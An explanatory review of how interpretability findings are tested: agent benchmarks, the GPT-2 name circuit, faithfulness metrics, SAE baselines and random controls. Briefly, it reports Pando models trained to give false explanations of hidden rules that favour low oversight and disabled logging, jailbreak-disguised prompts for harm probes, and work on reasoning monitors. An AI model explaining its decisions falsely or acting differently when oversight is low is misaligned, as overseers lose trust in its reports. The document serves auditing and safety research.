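An easier way to test an AI agent that does research is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as a published study. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the parts of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each part does. A second model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but the team found several reasons not to trust its score.

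The published answer may be incomplete. An earlier study described one attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. In a sample of 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time. The head may still behave as described on the original study's prompts, but an agent that noticed the exceptions would have lost marks even though its answer was more accurate.

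The agent may also recall or guess the answer rather than find it through experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the well-known "Mary and John" circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed specific attention heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. In another case, Claude was given only the task and guessed an explanation close to the published one.

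The team mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to find out how much the agent relied on memory. The agent's accuracy fell sharply once more than about 70 percent of the results were shuffled, so it was using the experiments to some extent. Below that level its accuracy barely changed, perhaps because it remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

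Matching conclusions is also a poor measure of research quality, because a simpler system that read a fixed set of results and planned no experiments scored about as well as the agent.

Haklay's team propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's output. An agent's grouping of heads counts as good if swaps within a group change the output less than swaps between groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 on five tasks, and published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The published groupings are clearly better than chance, but in some, the groups are not very distinct. The test can show that heads belong together, but not that the description of their shared job is right.

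### Continuous review

Someone who reads only the 2023 matrix paper won't learn that another team failed to replicate part of its evidence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes continuous review on a public platform, which would keep replications, negative results and corrections with the claims they concern. Many of these are now in blog comments, chat servers and social media threads, where they are easy to lose. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews and replications, which might encourage work that journals seldom reward. Planned tools would track each claim's assumptions and lower its rating if one proved false. The platform is still a proposal and has no users yet, so there are no results to judge it by.

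Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety studies, ran a replication fellowship in summer 2026. Many of its most interesting results came from repeating older experiments on newer models. It reports, for example, that Google's findings on how well monitors can follow a model's written reasoning still hold for models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is useful evidence about whether a safety finding lasts, but it concerns what models write, not their internal activity.

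Preregistering predictions and methods, as Bugaud proposes, would also prevent researchers from trying seven settings and reporting only the circuit they like best. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* mentions preregistration as something an automated audit could check. None of the repeat studies described here appears to have been preregistered, and it isn't clear whether anyone has published a preregistered interpretability study. Preregistration wouldn't have settled the dispute over permutations, though. Stander's team could have preregistered every prediction and seen them all come true, because the clock networks would have passed the same tests.

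## Tests of whether a circuit is the whole mechanism

The permutation networks were small enough for researchers to calculate how much accuracy an explanation guaranteed. That is much harder for a language model, so researchers who think they have found a whole mechanism usually test the claim by ablation. They switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. The best-known circuit tested this way is the one Wang and colleagues described in 2022 for completing a sentence with the right name. They published unusually strict tests of the circuit, one of which it failed, and other teams have since tested it further.

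### How GPT-2 Small picks a name

The task, called indirect object identification, is to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A simple rule solves all of these sentences by discarding the name that appears twice and outputting the other. On sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 Small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The average logit difference (the right name's score minus the wrong name's) is 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

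The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The circuit contains 26 of these heads, grouped into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
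| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", look back to "went" and produce a similar signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", look back to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

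There is good evidence for several of these roles. Wang's team replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences that switched both the repeated name and its position. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Switching only the position gave −0.99, and switching only the name gave 1.77, so the heads rely more on where the repeated name appeared than on which name it was.

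The team also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model works by spotting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should confuse it. They added a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part where John gives her something. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent.

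These experiments support causal claims about groups of heads. They don't show that the 26 heads are the whole mechanism.

### A toy model with two heads

Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever its score is positive. The score starts at −1, and two heads, A and B, each add 3.

| Heads working | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1 + 3 + 3 = 5 | Right |
| A only | −1 + 3 = 2 | Right |
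| B only | −1 + 3 = 2 | Right |
| Neither | −1 | Wrong |

Head A is sufficient for the right answer but not necessary, because the score is positive both with A alone and without A. The same is true of head B, so a researcher who removed one head at a time and looked only at the answers would conclude that neither head mattered.

Suppose a researcher finds A, misses B and proposes {A} as the circuit, which gives the right answer. To test whether the circuit is complete, the researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model. The circuit has nothing left and scores −1, but the model still has B and scores +2. If {A} had been the whole mechanism, the two scores would have been the same.

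In this toy model, the circuit scores 2 and the full model scores 5, which suggests that the circuit is incomplete. If B instead switches on only when A is missing, the circuit and the model both score 2, but removing A still leaves the circuit at −1 and the model at +2. GPT-2 Small's backup name movers behave much like this second version of B. When Wang's team ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

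### The circuit's results on its authors' tests

Wang and colleagues turned these ideas into three tests. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's, with every head outside the circuit ablated. C∖K is the circuit without some set of heads K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
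- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The minimality test involves searching for a set K of other heads to remove first, because a head may matter only when others are missing. In the toy model, removing A changes the answer only if B has already been removed.

To ablate a head, the team replaced its output with its average output on sentences that follow the same template but contain three different names. This keeps information about grammar but removes information about which name is repeated.

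In the faithfulness test, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name. The circuit also passed the minimality test, in which each head changed the score by at least 1 percent of the full model's logit difference, a low threshold.

A full completeness test would cover every subset of the 26 heads, about 67 million in all. Wang's team tried ten random subsets, then each class of heads, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then built sets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible. The largest they found was 3.09, which is 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. The faithfulness score is also 87 percent, but this is a coincidence. With those heads removed, the circuit and the model differed about as much as a model that can do the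 task differs from one that can't. The sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the team couldn't explain what the heads had in common.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's, but removing whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. Choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the less complete one. In the worst-case search, the two did about equally badly.

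The 26 heads also can't do the task by themselves. Wang's team kept the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, running in every test of the circuit. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those layers together left the model unable to do the task. The team left the role of the MLP layers to future work. They also said they didn't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and that they had skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

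### How far to trust a faithfulness score

The 87 percent figure depends on how the team did the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies and found that no two used the same method. They then re-measured the name circuit with changes to the method that another researcher might have made.

| Change to the original method | Effect on the circuit's score |
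|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit, not whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from a single other sentence, not an average | Lower |
| Ablate heads at every word, not only where the circuit doesn't use them | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Wang's team specified the circuit's connections and the words at which each head acts, so the closest test of their hypothesis ablates all other connections at those words. On that test, the median score was well over 100 percent. This is no better than 100 percent, because it means the circuit's output favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model's does, so the parts left out must, on balance, reduce that margin.

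An example with two sentences illustrates the last row of the table. Suppose the model's logit differences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, which gives a score of 100 percent. But the circuit scores 75 percent on one sentence and 200 percent on the other, and those scores average 137.5 percent. The circuit matches the model on average without matching it on either sentence. The same thing happened with the real circuit. Its scores on individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model barely prefers either name.

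Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting heads to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes has to include the parts that compute it. Setting heads to their averages preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Wang's 87 percent is therefore a score for choosing between two names once the model has established that a name should come next.

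A confidence interval can show how much a score might change with a different sample of sentences, once the researcher has settled on a method. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calculated such intervals for versions of the name circuit with 3 to 13 heads. The test runs the model on a sentence with altered names, copies in the circuit's activations from the original sentence, and measures how much of the original logit difference returns:

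recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1.

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop sampling when the results look good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee's intervals stay valid however often the researcher checks. With 2,000 samples, the simplest version of the method gives a margin of about 7 percentage points either way, while a version that uses the scores' low variance gives about half a point. With the second version, 102 samples were enough to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90 percent.

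The 13-head circuit recovered 97.2 percent, but a circuit of just three name movers recovered 96.4 percent. The name movers act near the end of the process, so their activations already reflect what earlier heads contributed to the answer. Copying them restores the answer without showing how the model reached it. Even a narrow interval around 96 percent is therefore almost no evidence that a circuit is complete. Asiaee notes more generally that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but can't show that this quantity is the right one to measure.

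Faithfulness can even favour the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made variants of published circuits by swapping some connections for an equal number of others. They compared circuits of the same size in pairs, checking whether the more faithful circuit was also the one whose answers agreed more often with the full model's on new sentences.

In comparisons between pairs of variants of the name circuit, the worse variant had the better faithfulness score in 6.1 percent of pairs when the ablation used values from other sentences, and in 24.7 percent when it used averages. For pairs that included the published circuit, the figures were 4.4 and 33.9 percent.

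The higher figures may overstate the problem, because the team always ablated with values from other sentences when measuring agreement on new sentences. A conflict between that measure and a score based on averages may only show that the two kinds of ablation give different results, as Miller's team had already found. The 6.1 percent is a fairer measure of how often the worse circuit scores better on faithfulness, and in those cases it agreed with the model on an average of only 2.75 percentage points fewer answers than the other circuit. This was more common among circuits found by automatic methods, where the worse circuit scored better in 13 to 24 percent of pairs across four tasks, depending on the method, even with values from other sentences.

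Geng and colleagues attribute these mistakes to "context distortion". The ablation replaces the input that a circuit's heads normally receive from the rest of the model with substitute values, and a circuit can score well because it happens to work with those values. To test this, the team restored some of the normal signals for 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which made success easier, but they counted a correction only if it also held on sentences they hadn't used in the search.

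### A patch that worked outside the circuit

If the circuit is complete, the parts of the model outside it shouldn't carry information that the model uses for the task. One experiment seemed to find such information in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang's team had found no significant contribution from that MLP.

Makelov and colleagues looked there for a direction carrying the position of the repeated name. They used distributed alignment search, which learns which direction to patch to produce a chosen change in the output. For comparison, they searched the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In the table, a reduction of more than 100 percent means that, after patching, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one on average.

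| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
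| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the single direction in the MLP cut the logit difference almost in half. If the MLP normally passed on the name's position, patching all of it should have had a similar effect, but this slightly strengthened the right answer. The learned direction worked through the mechanism described earlier, in which a difference that the output ignores activates a normally dormant pathway. Makelov's team could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, so patching a direction can also give a trustworthy result.

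Makelov's team called the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". Several developers of distributed alignment search objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They repeated the search and got similar numbers, with about 4 percent of answers changing for the MLP and 70 percent for the residual stream. They read the 4 percent as a failure to find anything, and pointed out that a logit difference can fall by half without changing any answers.

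A part can still matter without changing any answers by itself. In the toy model, removing head A lowers the score from 5 to 2, but the answer stays right. Makelov's team similarly argue that three parts, each cutting the logit difference by about half, would together reliably change the answer.

The reply also argues that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction. Its example is a tiny network from Makelov's paper that turns an input x into three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the input to the output. Wu and colleagues took the direction for that number, removed the part that the output ignores, and patched the rest from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction seemed to fail.

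This result comes from a difference in scaling. Makelov's team define patching for directions of length 1, but the part left over in the reply's calculation is shorter. Rescaled to length 1, it gives an output of 5, the full effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the discrepancy worse. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because this network has a single output that responds to only one direction. The example is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

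The rest of the dispute is mostly about the word "illusion". Wu's team prefer to call such directions discoveries about how the network represents information. Either way, the experiment gives no reason to add the MLP to the circuit, because the model doesn't normally use the direction this way.

Another result in the reply is more of a problem for the circuit, because it suggests that heads outside the circuit carry some of the information about the name's position. Two of the four S-inhibition heads are in layer 8. When Wu's team patched a learned direction across both, fewer than 20 percent of answers changed, and they needed all the heads in the layer to get the full effect. Counting changed answers understates small contributions, so this doesn't show how much any one head matters.

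### The sentences GPT-2 gets wrong

All these scores depend mostly on sentences that the model gets right. GPT-2 Small rated the wrong name as more likely in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. The rule "pick the name that appears once" would therefore match GPT-2 Small on 99.1 percent of them, although it only describes the task and contains no mechanism. Sentences that the model gets wrong are a better test of whether a circuit explains this particular model.

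Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5 percent of the sentences that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. Choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced about half of the errors, but the circuit reproduced fewer because it almost always picked the right name. Its faithfulness on the same test was 0.956, on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

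The team compared GPT-2's errors with correct answers that were equally close, because the errors might be close calls, which even a good approximation would often fail to reproduce. The circuit still reproduced the correct answers more often than the errors.

The team then searched for missing parts and added 63 head positions (a head acting at a particular word) to the original 26. On 26,000 new sentences, the expanded circuit reproduced 169 of the 225 errors (75.1 percent), up from 32 (14.2 percent). Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Circuits with similar random additions reproduced 17 to 41 percent of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20 percent. The gain therefore came largely from which heads the team added, not just from having more heads or making more mistakes.

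Some of the added heads read the object in the sentence, which the simple rule doesn't use. For the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, the team replaced what these heads had read, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. The object's influence passed partly through the S-inhibition heads, so the original circuit included the heads that produced the errors but not all of the inputs that caused them.

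The parts missing from the original circuit contribute to GPT-2's correct answers as well as its errors, at least when the ablation uses values from other sentences. When Zhang and colleagues ran this test, the larger circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 97.7 percent of correct answers, compared with 91.4 percent for the original. It also reproduced 61 percent of the errors, compared with 41 percent for the original.

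### How to word the claim

The evidence supports a fairly precise statement about the original measurement:

One test left GPT-2 Small's MLP layers and 26 of its attention heads running and set the other heads to their average values. On sentences from 15 templates, the model kept 87 percent of its average preference for the right name.

It also supports the causal claim that some of the heads detect the repeated name and others use that signal to steer the model towards the name that appears once. The evidence for this claim is the reversed signals and the successful prediction about repeating "Mary", so it doesn't depend on the exact faithfulness score.

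The 26-head circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small is not complete. It failed its authors' worst-case test, and later work found heads outside it that affect both right and wrong answers. It is accurate to say that the circuit accounts for much of the model's performance on the task, but calling it "the circuit for indirect object identification" is too strong. The audit of published claims counted this kind of wording as a gap. The claim "GPT-2 Small picks the name that appears once" also needs the word "usually", because the model's choice depends on other things too, such as the object being given. The 26 heads alone are not a reliable explanation of why the model chose the wrong name in a particular sentence.

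## Comparisons with baselines and known answers

The tests of the name circuit compared it with the model it came from, and researchers still had to decide how closely the two should match. Two other kinds of test can show more clearly when a method fails. Researchers can compare an interpretability method with a simpler method on a useful task, or they can try it on data or models in which they have planted the right answer.

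Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against both baselines and known answers. But they can't check an SAE's dictionary against the concepts a language model really uses, because no one has a list of those concepts. Low reconstruction error doesn't establish what the dictionary items mean either.

### Harmful requests behind new jailbreaks

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers on the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user intends harm. They counted a prompt as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

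The 4,046 training prompts included some disguised with four jailbreaks and some harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a nasty passage contains. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and included two jailbreaks and two kinds of harmless request that were not in the training data.

The team expected SAE classifiers to hold up better than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar data. A linear probe weighs thousands of activations at once, so it can fit accidental patterns in the training data. The team hoped that a classifier limited to a few SAE items would have to rely on concepts such as danger or violence, which ought to carry over to new jailbreaks.

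The results showed the opposite. The team measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier using a single SAE item couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 items, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

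Some of the loss happens inside the SAE. When a linear probe was trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, AUROC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, which means about 1 more pair in 20 was misranked. "Harmful intent" may also not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would capture it poorly. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

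Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison slightly disadvantaged SAEs. Early on, one of the SAE features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which distinguished the classes only because the harmless dataset contained questions and the other did not. The team removed this and similar differences from the data, which also kept the linear probe from learning them.

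DeepMind's team then gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority. It described the probing result as disheartening but not enough to justify the change by itself. Other groups had reported failures at steering, removing knowledge from models and other kinds of probing, and most of the successes with clear baselines came from narrow settings. The team kept SAEs as a tool and didn't tell others to drop them, though it suspected the field had over-invested in them.

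### A favourable finding that faded

The largest of the other probing studies first reported positive results. After a two-week research sprint, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels published a post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", which covered more than 60 classification tasks with varying amounts of training data. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27 percent of comparisons, and in 35 percent of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When many training labels were wrong, SAE probes won on more than 60 percent of tasks. The post now opens with a correction that describes the later results as "substantially more negative".

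Those later results are in Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The study covers 113 tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page. It looks for an SAE advantage in four conditions where ordinary probes should struggle: scarce data, a rare class, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. For the first two, the team tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods improved test scores when the method was chosen using only validation data. On average, it didn't. For the other two, the team compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, and the SAE probes did worse overall.

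Picking a method after seeing the test scores can make it appear to beat a baseline that is just as good. Suppose ten versions of an SAE probe and one baseline are all equally good, and their test scores differ only by luck. The best of the ten will beat the baseline 10 times in 11. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say that some of their early wins on noisy data came from taking the highest test scores. They couldn't reliably predict from validation data which method would win.

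A stronger baseline reduced another advantage of SAE probes. When every probe read only the last token of the prompt, SAE probes won 2.2 percent of the time. That rose to 19.6 percent when the team let the SAE probes use each item's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while the baseline still read one token. When the team added a baseline that could learn which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

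The study also explains in detail why one dictionary item failed. The item seemed to detect the phrase "living room", with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but it scored only 0.64 on French translations of them and didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Labelling the item "living room" would therefore have been too broad, even though the label fit the English test data.

### Planted features

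Researchers can get around the lack of known answers by generating the activations themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. They then trained four types of SAE and gave each one the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active items, which researchers wouldn't know when studying a real model.

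Reconstruction was measured by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average. Recovery was measured by comparing each true direction with the closest item in the dictionary.

In the more realistic version, where some features are far more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

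The contrast was sharper when every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, while one of the other types closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. So not all SAEs fail this way, but explained variance was a poor indicator of the failure, since the three failing types still explained about two thirds of the variance.

The planted features were independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text, where "doctor" and "hospital" tend to occur together. Korznikov's team argue that realistic data would only make recovery harder. That is plausible, but it means the 7 to 9 percent figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for SAEs trained on language models.

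In a real model, researchers can at least check whether the same features appear in dictionaries of different sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 items. They added items from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding an item improved the reconstruction, the item held information the smaller dictionary had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which was now counted twice.

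They found both kinds. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but the larger ones did more than add missing items, since some of their items merged several from the smaller ones.

The penalty on active items favours such mergers, as with the item for "French legal text", and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. In their example of three colours and three shapes, the larger dictionary has an item for each of the nine combinations, so it describes a blue square with one item instead of two. To look for such combinations, Leask's team trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary. The second SAE split an item for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

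The claim that "Einstein" is one of GPT-2's basic units depends on how large a dictionary the researcher chose to train. This dependence does not weaken the representational claim that the model's activations carry information about Einstein.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The scientists had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 percent false positive rate, even 20 independent tests have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

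In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) replaced BERT's learned weights with random ones and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model. Several patterns in the activations were significantly correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

The probe's result is a different kind of false alarm from the salmon's, because information about sentiment is present in the network. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so a review containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "delightful". The representational claim is therefore true, but the inference that the network learned to represent sentiment is wrong, since this network had learned nothing.

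Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on randomised copies of a network and checking whether the trained network does better. By luck alone, a probe would score higher on the trained network than on all of 99 random copies 1 time in 100. For probes, this check removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Méloux and colleagues call the check a very low bar, because doing better than a random network doesn't show which of several explanations of the trained network is right.

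SAEs have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on random versions of the Pythia language models. In many settings, a language model's explanations of the SAE features scored similarly to those for trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another they fixed the part that decides when each item is active. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the directions move as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or more.

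On activations from Gemma-2-2B, these baselines came close to ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the SAEs, where guessing would score 0.5. When a single item had to identify a concept, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On a test of editing one fact about a city while leaving others alone, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

The editing figure comes from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction that training favours. Two random directions in a model of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could still change the soft-frozen items substantially. With fully random directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62. Explained variance for one type of SAE dropped from 0.85 to 0.58.

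Those gaps suggest that training the directions helps. Still, some of the fully random versions did surprisingly well, and at one setting, one of them matched the ordinary SAE's score for identifying concepts. With more than 70,000 items to choose from, a few will line up with almost any concept. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, unless the score clearly beats a random baseline. Korznikov's team describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

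### Models with planted rules

A researcher can also train a known answer into a language model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input had ten labelled fields, and each rule used one to four of them. For example, a model might be trained to answer yes only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

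Some copies learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation that named the wrong fields, and some learned no explanation. These differences matter because an auditor who can ask the model for its rule may not need to look inside it. GPT-5.1 was given ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and wrote a rule. A second model then applied the rule to new cases.

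| What the auditor had | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE items | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Decision-tree search, no access to internals | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

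Each figure is the share of new decisions predicted correctly, with a margin of about 2 points. In every row except the first and last, the auditor had the information named in that row as well as the ten decisions.

Relevance patching and plain gradients, which both estimate how much each field affects the answer, were the only internal tools that helped consistently. Their advantage was larger for finding which fields mattered than for predicting decisions, because predicting decisions also required the auditor to work out exact thresholds. The SAE's scores distinguished relevant from irrelevant fields no better than chance.

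The last row complicates even the modest success. That program searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and took a vote among them. It did about as well as relevance patching when explanations were false, and better than plain gradients in two of the three columns for predictions about models with explanations. But the program was given the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know.

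The SAEs were also at a disadvantage. They came from a public collection trained on Gemma before Zhong's team added the rules, so there was no reason to expect their dictionaries to contain an item for any particular rule. The result is good evidence against using ready-made SAEs to discover what a small amount of extra training has taught a model, but weaker evidence about SAEs trained on the altered model.

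### What SAEs are still used for

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and their colleagues argue that critics have mostly tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. Probing and steering, they point out, both start with a concept someone has already named. An ordinary probe can learn that concept from labelled examples, and a prompt can ask the model to talk about it, but neither can list concepts that nobody thought to look for.

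A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest hypotheses that researchers then test without it. For example, a researcher who wants to know why some headlines get more clicks can train an SAE on headlines and see which of its features predict clicks. If one feature seems to stand for surprise, the researcher can have people label a new set of headlines for surprise and check whether those labels predict clicks. The finding would rest on the labels and the new headlines, so a flawed SAE would waste some time but wouldn't make the conclusion false.

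The question-mark item that DeepMind's team found is a small example of such a discovery. But discoveries need baselines too. Kantamneni's team used SAE items to find that AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often than human ones. They later found the same flaw with ordinary logistic regression. SAEs may still have an advantage when a dataset has several flaws, because a single probe gives one direction while an SAE separates many items. The items were also quicker to inspect with existing tools.

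Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, defends a different use in a discussion of the DeepMind post. Marks and colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, in data where profession and gender were correlated. They identified and removed the items related to gender, without needing any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists.

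Anthropic was still developing SAEs in 2026. Its June *Circuits Updates* called them a valuable tool and introduced a version that works with averages over a whole turn of a conversation. The company has also explored other methods. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that Anthropic has learned a great deal from SAEs and related tools but that they "don't speak for themselves", and presents a method that describes activations in ordinary text. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work full time on SAEs and similar methods.

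### How much one failure should count

The DeepMind experiment raised confidence that Gemma's activations contain information about harmful intent, because a linear probe could read it almost perfectly under new jailbreaks. It lowered confidence that any single item in those SAEs stands for harmful intent. It is harder to say whether the experiment should also lower confidence that SAEs find the model's own concepts.

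How strongly a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) failure to beat a baseline counts against it depends on how often a good SAE would also fail. Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier generalise. Commenters on Kantamneni and Engels's post add that the concept might be spread over many SAE latents when the classifier can use only a few, or might not be represented at the one layer the study used.

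Suppose someone is 50 percent confident that an SAE has captured the model's concepts, and thinks an SAE that failed to capture them would lose to a linear probe 90 percent of the time. If a successful SAE would lose only 20 percent of the time, a loss should lower their confidence to 18 percent. If a successful SAE would lose 60 percent of the time, as Marks's argument might suggest, a loss should lower their confidence only to 40 percent.

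Several failures lower confidence more than one does. Under the second set of assumptions, three independent losses would reduce it to 23 percent. But the published failures aren't independent, since many involve similar SAEs and the same sort of task, so the true figure would be somewhere between 23 percent and the figure after a single loss. DeepMind's team reasoned similarly when it said that no single negative result was a strong reason to change course.

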